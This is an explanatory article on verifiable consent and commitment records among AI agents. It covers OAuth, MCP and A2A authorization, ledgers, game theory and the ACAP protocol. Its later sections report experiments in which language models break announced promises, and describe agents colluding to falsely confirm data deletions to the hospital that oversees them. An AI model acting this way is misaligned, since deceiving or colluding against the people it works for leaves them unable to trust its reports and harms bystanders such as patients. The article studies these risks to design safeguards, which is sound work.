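# Verifiable commitments and consent among AI agents: records, revocation and false claims

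## Consent and commitment between AI agents: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling an online service or another agent, on someone's behalf. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which act only on their users, and from ordinary software, which cannot work from vague instructions. Agents that belong to different organisations now ask one another for data, computing time and money. Someone has to permit each request, and often someone has to promise something in return. Engineers have therefore proposed designs in which agents record permissions and promises in a form that other agents can check. Most of the designs date from 2025 and 2026, and many exist only as preprints or drafts.

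### A hospital, a laboratory and a contractor

Suppose a hospital holds a dataset of patient records. A laboratory wants to study it, so the laboratory's agent asks the hospital's agent for permission to run queries, and the hospital's agent agrees. The laboratory's agent then hands part of the analysis to a contractor's agent. All three agents share a pool of 100 GPU-hours a day (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing). Some weeks later, the hospital withdraws its consent.

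The hospital, the laboratory and the contractor are the *principals*, the people or organisations the agents act for. The law does not recognise the agents themselves as parties, which is why Chan and colleagues want "identity binding", which means first authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions.

*Consent* is permission, from a party entitled to give it, for another party to use data or a resource in stated ways. If the contractor's agent sent a well-formed message opening the patient records to everyone, that would not be consent, because the agent is not entitled to give that permission. A *grant* is one recorded permission from one party to another. When the laboratory's agent passes all or part of its permission to the contractor's agent, that is *delegation*. When the hospital withdraws a grant before it expires, that is *revocation*.

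The hospital also attaches conditions. For example, the laboratory must delete the query results when the study ends and must not try to identify the patients. The laboratory's agent agrees to these conditions, which is called *acceptance of terms*. Acceptance goes from the laboratory to the hospital, the opposite direction to consent. People confuse the two because in everyday speech they say that both sides have "consented".

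A *commitment* is a promise by one party to another to do or not do something. Accepting terms usually involves making commitments, such as to delete the results, but a commitment can also stand alone, as when the laboratory's agent promises the other two to take at most 40 GPU-hours a day from the pool. Cryptographers also use "commitment" for an unrelated way of fixing a value now and revealing it later. The name "hash commitment" distinguishes this from a promise.

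A *consent record* is a machine-readable entry stating who permitted or accepted what, under which terms, and when. It can record either permission or acceptance, and many designs record only one. An ordinary access token, of the kind described below, is evidence that the hospital gave the laboratory access, but not that the laboratory agreed to anything. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a consent protocol called ACAP. Its "ConsentRecord" holds the calling agent's decision about the terms of the service it calls, which is acceptance rather than consent in the sense above. Kadaboina intends it to run alongside existing access controls, and both would be needed. If the laboratory published the query results, a hospital with only the token could show that it had granted access, but not what the laboratory had promised. With only the acceptance, it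 could show that the laboratory knew the rules, but not what the hospital had permitted.

### Hashes, signatures and credentials

Nearly all of these records rest on a few cryptographic tools, and people tend to credit the tools with more than they can do.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common method, turns an input of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. The laboratory's agent can therefore keep the hash of the terms it accepted, and if the hospital later produces a version with an extra clause, the hashes will not match. Kadaboina uses hashes this way, so that an acceptance stays tied to one wording even after the web page with the terms has gone. However, a hash does not show who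 created it, because anyone can compute one for any text, including a false one.

A *digital signature* identifies the author. It is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose the hospital's agent signs the sentence "The laboratory may query the dataset until 31 December 2026." The contractor's agent checks the signature with the hospital's public key, and the check passes. If somebody changes 2026 to 2027, the check fails. A pass means that someone who held the hospital's secret key signed those words. It does not establish when they signed, as Kadaboina notes, and a signature made with a stolen key also passes.

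An *attestation* is a signed statement about a system's identity, software or conduct, made by the system itself or by something that vouches for it. The signature shows who made the statement, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe it. AGNTCY, an open-source project that began at Cisco, issues identity badges for agents. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) states that a valid badge establishes where an agent comes from, and that trusting the issuer is a separate decision.

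A *credential* is a signed token that an agent presents to show that it holds a permission. A simple one for the laboratory's agent might contain these fields:

- issuer: the hospital's authorization service
- holder: the laboratory's agent
- permission: query the patient dataset
- valid at: the hospital's data server only
- expires: 17:00 today

The data server checks the signature, reads the fields, and answers or refuses. Many tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a train ticket without a name on it. A token can instead include the fingerprint of a key, so that the agent presenting the token must also prove that it holds that key. AGNTCY has published a sample credential that does this and also lists which agent is acting for whom, but AGNTCY does not issue such credentials yet.

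### What OAuth, MCP and A2A do

OAuth is the web standard that lets you give one website access to your account on another without sharing your password. Agents mostly use it through two newer protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects it to other agents, including those of other organisations. Both are already deployed. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in insurance, supply chains and IT operations, among other fields. These figures come from the protocols' promoters, and download counts don't measure the number of users.

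The current rules for access over MCP, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), follow OAuth. Applied to the example, the exchange goes like this:

1. The laboratory's agent sends the hospital's data server a request with no token.
2. The server refuses. Its reply should name the permission the agent would need, called a *scope* (the specification's own example is "files:read"), and the agent learns from the server which authorization server issues tokens for it.
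3. The agent applies to that authorization server. If a person has to approve, a browser window opens and the person approves or doesn't.
4. The authorization server issues an access token, and the agent attaches it to its request and to every later one.
5. The data server checks that the token has not expired and that the issuer made it for this server and no other.

If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should refuse with a different error that names the missing scope, so that the agent can request it. All of this is optional, and an MCP server with no access control still conforms to the protocol.

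A2A deals with the handover from the laboratory to the contractor. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an agent publishes an "agent card" listing its abilities and contact address; agents that need help look up the card and send a task, and no person has to arrange the handover. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. The calling agent obtains its credentials outside the protocol, and the receiving agent must check them on every request.

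Since the stable version, an agent can also stop in the middle of a task and ask for authority it lacks. The contractor's agent might find that it needs a second table of patient data. It pauses, as does the laboratory's agent, and the request is passed up until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY quotes the current draft of the specification, which leaves open what the resulting permission covers, what form it takes, how long it is valid and how anyone revokes it. AGNTCY has a reason to emphasize this gap because it promotes its own identity service, but the quoted text is clear. AGNTCY also points out that an A2A request has no field for the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from free text. A hospital with the rule "contractors may count patients but not list them" would have nothing definite in the request to check against the rule, unless both sides added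 a field of their own.

Even with those gaps closed, the protocols would establish only whether an agent may call a service. Kadaboina argues that they have no place for the conditions of use. In his example of a data-analysis service, these conditions would cover whether the caller may keep the output after the session, pool results from several principals or pass them to a third agent, and whether it must warn its principal before an expensive call. He writes that OAuth scopes are "discrete, static, and binary", so they cannot express such terms.

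That is a little too strong, because OAuth has an extension he cites, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a caller describe in structured fields what it wants to do. A better reason for keeping the questions apart is that their answers can be checked at different times. When a request arrives, the data server can check what comes with it, such as the caller's identity, the scope and the expiry time, but however detailed the token is, the server cannot check whether the laboratory will delete the results in March. A condition on later conduct needs a promise and, afterwards, some evidence of whether the promise was kept.

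Terms can also change after an agent accepts them. When a website revises its terms, users see a banner at their next login. Kadaboina finds no equivalent in MCP or A2A, so an agent can keep working for months under terms the other side has already replaced.

It is harder to say how badly agents behave at present. Kadaboina cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents, as evidence that agents ignore even basic signals. For only 6 of the agents did developers explicitly state that their web crawlers respect robots.txt (the file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone), and for 16 they gave no clear statement. But these figures count what developers said, and an agent may respect robots.txt even if its developer doesn't say so.

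### Why agents strain consent methods made for people

Online consent already had problems before AI agents arrived. Kadaboina once built a system that stored exactly which version of a consumer company's terms each user had accepted, and when. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records were worthless as evidence that anyone had understood the terms or kept to them.

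Those methods assume one person, one decision and one service. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where thirty specialists discussed where that assumption fails. Its findings are expert judgement, not measurement. In one case, an agent trying to book a restaurant table gives the first provider its user's address. The booking fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first provider still has the address, an outcome the user never chose. Agents may also act faster than any human could review. The workshop participants thought that asking the user to approve every step would not solve this, because people would click through the requests as they click through cookie banners.

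It can also be unclear who agreed, because developers copy agents, update them and shut them down, sometimes within minutes. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for one running copy with its own user, memory and tools, because two copies of the same agent can behave differently. Kadaboina applies this to acceptance of terms. The instance that read a ban on "aggregation" and agreed to it may be replaced by another with the same name but a different model, which reads the word more loosely. Nobody has lied, but the agent now acting never made the recorded judgement. IETF's *AAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft and so a working document, points out that even without a replacement, the same agent with identical permissions can behave differently depending on its inputs and conversation history.

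Agents also pass work on. If the hospital withdraws its consent while the contractor's agent is halfway through a job, that agent may not receive the news and may carry on, believing it still has permission. Jenkins and colleagues add that later recipients may already have stored the data.

The principal may also never see the terms. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, covers contracts made by electronic agents. Kadaboina reads it as binding the human principal to such a contract even if the principal did not know of it. The laboratory's director could then be bound by a deletion clause that no human at the laboratory has read.

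### Whose consent, and what a relying agent must find out

The hospital's permission also does not amount to permission from its patients. Whether the hospital may allow access to their records without asking them depends on the law and on what it told them when it collected the data, and may differ between clinical and commercial studies. A patient's genetic record contains information about siblings too, even if they have never been to the hospital. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that agents acting for several parties will need ways to negotiate group consent. They ask whose consent should govern when an agent's actions affect bystanders who never dealt with it, but leave the question open.

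The *relying agent*, the agent that must decide whether to act on another's claim of consent, has to deal with all this. For example, the contractor's agent might ask the hospital's data agent for records and present a credential that it says came through the laboratory. The data agent then has to settle four questions.

- **Was consent given?** A valid signature from the hospital's key goes a long way here, provided nobody has stolen the key.
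- **Was it given by someone entitled to give it?** The hospital needs authority over these records, and the laboratory needs the right to pass its permission on. Neither fact is in the signature.
- **Was it given for this use?** A scope that allows queries leaves open whether the contractor may use the answers to train a product of its own.
- **Does it still hold?** If the hospital signed on Monday and withdrew on Wednesday, the signature will still pass every check on Friday.

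## How a shared record can keep agents cooperating

A record of permissions and promises can give agents that work together the same view of the facts, and it can make their promises credible. Some records do the first well but are useless for the second.

### One order for all the bookings

Suppose the hospital's agent has booked 40 of today's 100 GPU-hours. The laboratory's agent and the contractor's agent both check the pool before either books, see 60 hours free, and each book all 60, so the pool is overbooked by 60 hours. Neither agent has lied or broken a promise, and the figure each acted on was true when it looked.

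One remedy is to put every booking in a single list and count a new booking only if it fits in the hours left by the valid bookings above it. If the list is "hospital 40, laboratory 60, contractor 60", the laboratory gets its hours and the contractor doesn't. If the contractor's booking comes second, the contractor gets its hours instead. Either order works as long as all three agents see the same one. If the laboratory and the contractor each have a copy that puts their own booking ahead of the other's, both will start their jobs and overbook the pool again.

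If all three principals trust one company, that company could keep the list on its own server. Parties who would rather not depend on a single operator can use a ledger. Several of them hold copies, and an agreed procedure sets the order of entries and exposes later changes.

### Why private messages fall short

Agents without a list can message one another to try to become sure, but for some purposes no number of messages is enough, as Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Their main example is the coordinated attack problem, an older puzzle.

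Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". He won't attack unless he knows it arrived, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B won't attack unless he knows the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. This never ends, even if every message gets through.

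To prove this, suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then B has never heard of the attack. Halpern and Moses conclude that under any correct plan, neither general ever attacks.

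The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Eφ stands for "everyone knows φ", then common knowledge of φ is

Cφ = Eφ ∧ EEφ ∧ EEEφ ∧ …

Each delivered message adds at most one level of "I know that you know", and the generals need every level. Reliable delivery doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender can't tell which. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the message has arrived. The recipient doesn't know when the message was sent, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows. Each further level takes another second. The generals can reach every level only if the uncertainty about timing is removed, for example with a clock that everyone can read and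 a known limit on delays.

Computers routinely reach agreements because most tasks need less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define a weaker state in which everyone learns a fact within some short interval of one another. They compare this interval to the "window of vulnerability" in a database with copies at several sites, when the sites are still recording a new transaction and their histories differ. They also observe that if several processors share one memory and know only what it contains, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge.

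A ledger imitates such a shared memory, except that each agent reads its own copy and the copies lag. Halpern and Pass (2017), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, worked out how much survives the lag. They call an agent honest if it has followed the ledger's procedure since joining, and they use two properties:

- Consistency: once T later entries follow an entry in one honest agent's copy, that entry stays in place in every honest agent's copy from then on.
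- Growth: whatever length one honest agent's copy has now, every other honest agent's copy will have at least that length within a time Δ.

Consistency alone is not enough, because the laboratory's copy might show a contract as settled while the hospital's copy has stopped growing. With both properties, all honest agents will know within Δ that the entry is settled, will know within Δ that the others know, and so on, including agents that join later. The proof assumes an idealised ledger. Bitcoin's protocol has the two properties only with high probability and under conditions such as an honest majority.

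That is more than enough for booking GPU-hours. If T is 6, the laboratory's agent waits for six more entries after its booking, then starts the job.

In an example from Halpern and Pass, two parties want to sign a contract only if some event appears on the ledger, and a party that signs alone suffers an unlimited loss. Each can safely sign once the event has settled in its own copy of the ledger, provided that the deadline allows at least 2Δ. If the signatures must also go on the ledger, the parties need a guarantee that an honest party's entry will be added within a fixed time. Otherwise, one party might post its signature on Monday while the other's sits in a queue until Friday.

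A shared record can be wrong even when every agent has the same copy. *A Formal Treatment of Contract Signature* (2020) models signatures on a public ledger as "common assent", which is much like common knowledge except that the signed statement need not be true. For example, all three agents may have signed an entry that puts the pool at 100 GPU-hours on a day when its operator has cut it to 80.

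### When a recorded promise is worth keeping

For the second job, suppose that the laboratory and the contractor have promised each other to stay within agreed shares of the pool. The ledger holds both promises, the signatures are valid, and nobody disputes the wording. The payoffs are as follows, with the laboratory's first:

| | Contractor keeps to its share | Contractor overdraws |
|---|---|---|
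| Laboratory keeps to its share | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| Laboratory overdraws | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If the contractor keeps its promise, the laboratory gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by breaking it. If the contractor breaks its promise, the laboratory gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. The laboratory does better by overdrawing in both cases. The contractor can reason the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

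Now suppose that someone detects a breach, and pins it on the right agent, with probability q. The culprit then loses 4, perhaps from a deposit. Overdrawing against a partner who keeps faith now brings 5 − 4q on average, so keeping faith pays when

5 − 4q < 3, that is, when q > 0.5.

A breach gains the laboratory 2, so the expected penalty must exceed 2 to deter it. A penalty of 10 is enough if the detection rate is above 0.2, but a penalty of 1 is too small even if detection is certain. If either the detection rate or the penalty is zero, recording the promises doesn't change the laboratory's choice between 5 and 3.

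A record can still help raise q, because a breach is hard to prove if nobody can show what was promised. It can also give whoever holds the deposit clear grounds for keeping it. But somebody has to measure the actual GPU use, which a signed promise doesn't show.

If the monitor also falsely accuses a faithful agent with probability f, the expected payoff from keeping a commitment falls to 3 − 4f, and the condition becomes q − f > 0.5. A monitor that catches 70% of breaches but falsely accuses 25% of faithful agents does not meet this condition.

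The calculation also assumes that the partner keeps its promise. If each agent promised to keep to its share only as long as the other did, an agent whose partner overdraws can overdraw too without breaking its promise or facing a penalty. Mutual overdrawing therefore remains a stable outcome, and the agents still have to start by both keeping to their shares.

### Social commitments

Before anyone can punish a breach, the parties have to agree on what counts as one. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, developed the standard formal treatment, called *social commitments*, long before language-model agents existed. The usual notation, as in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019), is C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if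 the antecedent holds. The hospital's deletion clause would look like this:

C(laboratory, hospital, the study has ended, the query results are gone)

Earlier languages for agents defined a promise as the sender's intention to do what it promised. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains that nobody can verify an intention without seeing the agent's inner workings. A social commitment instead exists because of the message, and any observer of the exchange can confirm that the agent sent that message.

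Singh's commitments have a life cycle of six operations:

| Operation | Who performs it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The laboratory's agent accepts the deletion clause |
| Discharge | Debtor | The laboratory deletes the results |
| Cancel | Debtor | The laboratory announces that it will not delete them |
| Release | Creditor | The hospital tells the laboratory it may keep them |
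| Delegate | Debtor | The contractor takes over the duty to delete |
| Assign | Creditor | Another hospital takes over the right to have them deleted |

"Delegate" here means handing over a duty, whereas delegation elsewhere in this subject means passing on a permission. An agent can receive one without the other. For example, the contractor's agent may receive access to the patient data without taking on the duty to delete anything, in which case the laboratory still has that duty. A debtor who cancels a commitment has broken the promise unless the terms allow cancellation or provide for compensation.

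A working system has to track the state of each commitment between these operations. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which proposes a design for agents without a central controller, uses nine states. A commitment becomes binding when the other party accepts that exact version of the proposal, and active when there is evidence that its condition holds. If the debtor reports that the work is finished, the commitment stays open until the other party has checked the evidence. Weak evidence does not count as a violation, so if the laboratory sends a deletion log that the hospital finds unconvincing, the commitment stays open but is not yet broken. That seems fair to the debtor, though a commitment may stay open forever if nobody can prove it was fulfilled.

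The terms also have to stay fixed. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) gives the example of a buyer and a seller who trade repeatedly, so that several commitments of the same kind are open at once. Each commitment needs its own details, which must not change while it is open. If the laboratory runs four studies for the hospital, the record must show which results and which promise "the laboratory deleted the results" refers to.

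### Programs that read each other's code

In theory, cooperation can be in each player's interest without any penalty. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player lets a program decide for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the simplest case, the CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

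Suppose the laboratory and the contractor both use a CliqueBot in the dilemma above. Each gets 3. If the laboratory switches to any other program, the contractor's CliqueBot defects and the laboratory gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation holds even in a single round, without a monitor or a deposit. Tennenholtz proved that, roughly, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that any ordinary equilibrium also carries over, including bad ones in which both programs defect without reading anything.

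CliqueBots are brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two of them defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. FairBot, one of several alternatives researchers have tried, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs.

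Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so each one cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability, say 5%, and simulates the other the rest of the time. The chain then ends after about 20 runs on average. A program that always defects would earn only 1.2 on average against such a program (5 in one case out of 20, otherwise 1), compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. But with three players, a program that simulates has to run two others, so each run starts 1.9 new ones on average and the expected number of runs grows exponentially.

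*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that language models read the opponent's code and judge what it will do. This works for code too messy for formal proof, but it lacks the certainty of a proof because a model can misread the code, and an opponent could write it to be misread.

All of these schemes assume that an agent runs the program it shows. The laboratory could publish a CliqueBot and run something else. A hash of the program on a ledger would establish which version the laboratory had published, but the contractor also needs an attestation from a source it trusts that this version is running and controls the laboratory's GPU requests. For a language-model agent, "the program" would include the model, its instructions and its tools. Few companies will want to show all of that to a stranger, and even someone who could inspect it all would find it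 hard to predict what the agent will do.

### Experiments with contracts and promises

Contracts between artificial agents predate the current language models. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error, each trying to maximise its own reward. Before playing a game, the agents could agree to binding transfers of reward that depended on what happened in it. The researchers proved that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough and the agents can observe everything, every equilibrium of a certain standard kind gives the group the highest possible total reward. In experiments with deep learning, the agents had trouble learning to use contracts, so the researchers devised a training method that led to high total rewards.

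The best evidence on language models comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They put six models through four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. They ran the games both alone and with several mechanisms that might support cooperation. In the contract version, each model proposed a set of payments between players that depended on their actions. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning one took effect if they all accepted it.

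With the payoffs above, a suitable contract would be "whoever overdraws pays 3 to a partner who did not". An agent that overdraws against a faithful partner then gets 2 instead of 5, and a faithful agent gets 3 even if its partner overdraws.

The results are on a scale where 0% is what the players get if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

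| Mechanism | Average over the models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner for many rounds | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent history | 32% | not measured |
| New partners, with longer chains of history | 23% | not measured |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

The two rows on new partners come closest to a shared ledger of past conduct that carries no penalty. Such a record raised cooperation, but much less than contracts did. Adding information about the partners' earlier partners seems to have reduced cooperation, although the error margins of the two figures overlap. In theory the longer histories should help, because they show whether someone defected out of greed or to punish a cheat, but the models did not manage to use them that way.

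The 80% for contracts is encouraging, but Tewolde and colleagues built enforcement into the game. Once the players accepted a contract, payments were automatic and nobody could hide an action, so q, as used above, was 1. If the payment of 3 fell due only when someone noticed the breach, the contract would work only for q above two-thirds. Good contracts were also harder to write in some games than in others. Nearly all the proposals in the public goods game made cooperation the best choice, but in a game about trust most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time.

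The 7% baseline may not be typical either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people, who cooperate in 20% to 50% of cases across studies of the prisoner's dilemma. None of the models fell within that range, as some never cooperated and the others cooperated far more than people do. How much a contract can increase cooperation therefore depends heavily on which models are playing, and probably on how the researchers instruct them.

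Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested promises with no enforcement. They gave nine models the rules of six games for three to five players, told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Most did so in 54% to 68% of scenarios, and the lowest, Qwen3-30B, did so in 29%.

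In one of the games, three players start with five tokens each and can contribute them to a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. If everyone promises five and contributes it, each ends up with 7.5. If one player keeps its tokens instead, it ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each. The models broke their promises 38.4% of the time when doing so would benefit them but hurt the group, as in this example. They did so 72.9% of the time when it would benefit them and harm nobody, such as by staying home when two others had already said they would volunteer and only one was needed. The headline figure of 56.6% therefore includes many broken promises that few people would call betrayal.

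A bigger problem with using the result to measure how well models keep their word is that the models did not choose their promises. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements to cover every combination, and the prompt told the models to maximise their payout. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. That is possible, but a model might also promise only what it already planned to do. They also report that most of the models' explanations for breaking a promise showed no sign that the models had noticed doing so. This is weak evidence, though, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes a better test for this purpose, in which models play repeated games and make their own promises after a private planning stage. This can show whether a model planned to break a promise before making it.

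The experiments fit the simple calculation. Models often break promises when there is no penalty, but they mostly cooperate when a contract is enforced automatically. Neither Tewolde's team nor Shi's tested agreements where a monitor catches only some breaches, and most real agreements between companies' agents would be of this kind.

### The same tools can bind a cartel

Binding promises are just as useful to agents that conspire against someone else. Suppose the hospital can't observe deletions, so it asks the laboratory and the contractor to report on each other. They sign a side agreement to confirm each other's deletions even if they didn't happen, and whoever tells the hospital the truth forfeits a deposit. The mechanisms that made their honest promises credible now help them keep up a lie. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion in their own work. Their games count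 only the players' payoffs, so a contract that benefited every player but harmed the patients would have scored as a success.

The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel made this argument about price-fixing in 2019, using the example of *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. In his scenario, a smart contract records any sale that departs from the cartel's agreed price and automatically punishes the seller, and no member can change the rules afterwards. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, classes this as informal reasoning and raises the question of how accurate information about real sales would get onto the blockchain.

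A shared record helps a cartel hold together only if it captures what the members do, as with any other group. A member who gives secret discounts is as hard to catch as a laboratory that uses unmetered GPUs. But when the agents trade on the shared ledger itself, such discounts are easier to catch because every sale leaves an entry that the other members can read.

A second response is to reward betrayal. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) considers a client who pays two cloud companies for the same computation and compares their answers. The companies could avoid the work by agreeing on a made-up answer, and the paper includes a secret "Colluder's Contract" that would bind them to it. To prevent this, the client takes a deposit from each company and offers a "Traitor's Contract" that encourages one to report the other. A game-theoretic analysis shows that, under moderate assumptions,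 two rational companies would then do the work honestly. The researchers also ran the contracts on the Ethereum network to measure their cost. The hospital could copy the scheme because it sets the terms for both the laboratory and the contractor, but shoppers who face a cartel of sellers' agents have no contract in which to demand a deposit.

A public ledger may not give regulators useful evidence either, because the Colluder's Contract is secret and colluders could record only the parts that look harmless. Publicity can even help them, since a cartel needs to know what its members are doing. Seeing which strategies others have committed to is itself a form of transparency, according to the review of algorithmic collusion.

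## What a consent record contains and how agents use it

Standards for recording consent existed before agents needed them. Kantara Initiative's *Consent Receipt Specification* (2017) describes a record that a company keeps as its authority to use someone's personal data, and a receipt for the person who consented. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* provides a vocabulary for writing terms of use that software can read. Each rule is a permission, prohibition or duty concerning an action on an asset, possibly under a constraint. In "do not export patient rows for commercial purposes", the action is exporting, the asset is the patient rows and the constraint is the commercial purpose. IEEE (2026) published the newest of these standards, number 7012, in January. It reverses the usual roles, so that a person, or software acting for them, proposes one or more standard agreements from a list that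 a neutral body maintains, and the company may accept one. Nobody negotiates the wording, and both sides sign and keep matching records.

The Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol (ACAP), from Kadaboina's preprint of April 2026, applies similar ideas to two agents. It borrows ODRL's vocabulary and adds what ODRL lacks, a way to track an agreement while the terms change. So far it consists of a specification, a Python library and one demonstration. (An unrelated draft, by Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, uses the same initials for a type of credential.)

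Despite its name, ACAP records the caller's acceptance of terms, not consent, so the hospital still has to issue an access token. Kadaboina reverses the roles in one place, where he writes that ACAP covers what the caller "agreed the callee may do". The *callee* is the agent that provides the service, here the hospital's, but in his design the terms restrict the caller.

### The policy document

The hospital's agent publishes its terms of service as a *PolicyDocument*, with seven fields:

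| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1.0 |
| Hash | SHA-256 hash of the document, calculated with this field empty |
| Effective date | 1 September |
| Supersedes | 2.0.0 |
| Claims | The clauses, in order |
| Publisher | The identifier of the hospital's agent |
| Human-readable version | The address of a web page with the same terms |

The hash field has to be empty during the calculation because writing the hash into the document changes the document.

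Each clause also has fields. Suppose the hospital forbids the laboratory to pass the rows of individual patients to anyone else, but doesn't mind if it shares simple counts. The clause might contain:

- identifier: share-1
- place in the written terms: section 3.4
- type: prohibition (the other types are permission and obligation)
- action: distribute
- asset: patient rows
- constraint: none
- in force since version: 2.0.0
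- category and dimension: health data, third-party sharing

The last line is optional, and only add-ons to the protocol use it. The identifier is more important because it lets the laboratory's agent identify the clauses that have changed. A clause must keep its identifier from version to version unless its meaning changes, in which case the hospital must retire the old identifier and assign a new one.

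This relies on the hospital to say when a meaning has changed. If the hospital widens "patient rows" to include counts but keeps the identifier share-1, the document's hash will change, so the laboratory's agent can tell that something is different. But if the agent looks only for new identifiers, it won't find the change. Comparing the text of every clause would be safer.

### The consent record

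The laboratory's agent answers with a *ConsentRecord*:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Record identifier and previous record | Together these link the records into a chain |
| Caller, callee and principal | The laboratory's agent, the hospital's agent and the laboratory |
| Policy version and hash | The exact wording that the agent read |
| Parsed claims | One entry for every clause |
| Decision | Accepted, rejected or conditional |
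| Time of the decision | When the agent decided |
| Valid until | A date, or an event such as a new policy version |
| Configuration fingerprint | A hash of the caller's model, tools and settings |
| Signature | Optional |

A consent record has an entry for each clause, in which the agent states whether it understood the clause, whether it disputes it and, if so, why. If the agent leaves out a clause, the record is invalid.

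Suppose the policy has two more clauses. Clause delete-1 requires the laboratory to delete the query results when the study ends, and reident-1 forbids it from trying to identify patients. The laboratory's agent marks all three clauses as understood but disputes share-1, explaining that a contractor doing part of the analysis needs patient rows. Its decision is therefore "conditional".

### From first contact to the first query

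The full exchange goes like this:

1. The laboratory's agent reads the hospital's agent card, which states that ACAP is required and gives the policy's version, address and hash.
2. The laboratory's agent downloads the policy, computes its hash and compares the result with the card.
3. It goes through the clauses and sends its consent record to an address on the card.
4. The hospital's agent checks that the record covers every clause and that its hash matches the current policy.
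5. Before each request for a service, the laboratory's agent checks the clauses that apply and sends a record of its decision, called an *AdherenceEvent*.
6. It makes the request. The hospital's agent looks up the consent record and either provides the service or refuses.

For the last step, the agent card has to list the clauses that govern each service:

| Service | Governing clauses | Result for the laboratory |
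|---|---|---|
| Count patients | delete-1, reident-1 | Available |
| Export patient rows | delete-1, reident-1, share-1 | Blocked |

When the laboratory's agent asks for an export, it gets an error that names share-1 as the reason. Marking share-1 as "not understood" would have had the same effect. Kadaboina prefers this to rejecting the whole policy because a complete stop could make other agents' work fail too. The laboratory can keep counting patients while people at both organisations discuss the contractor.

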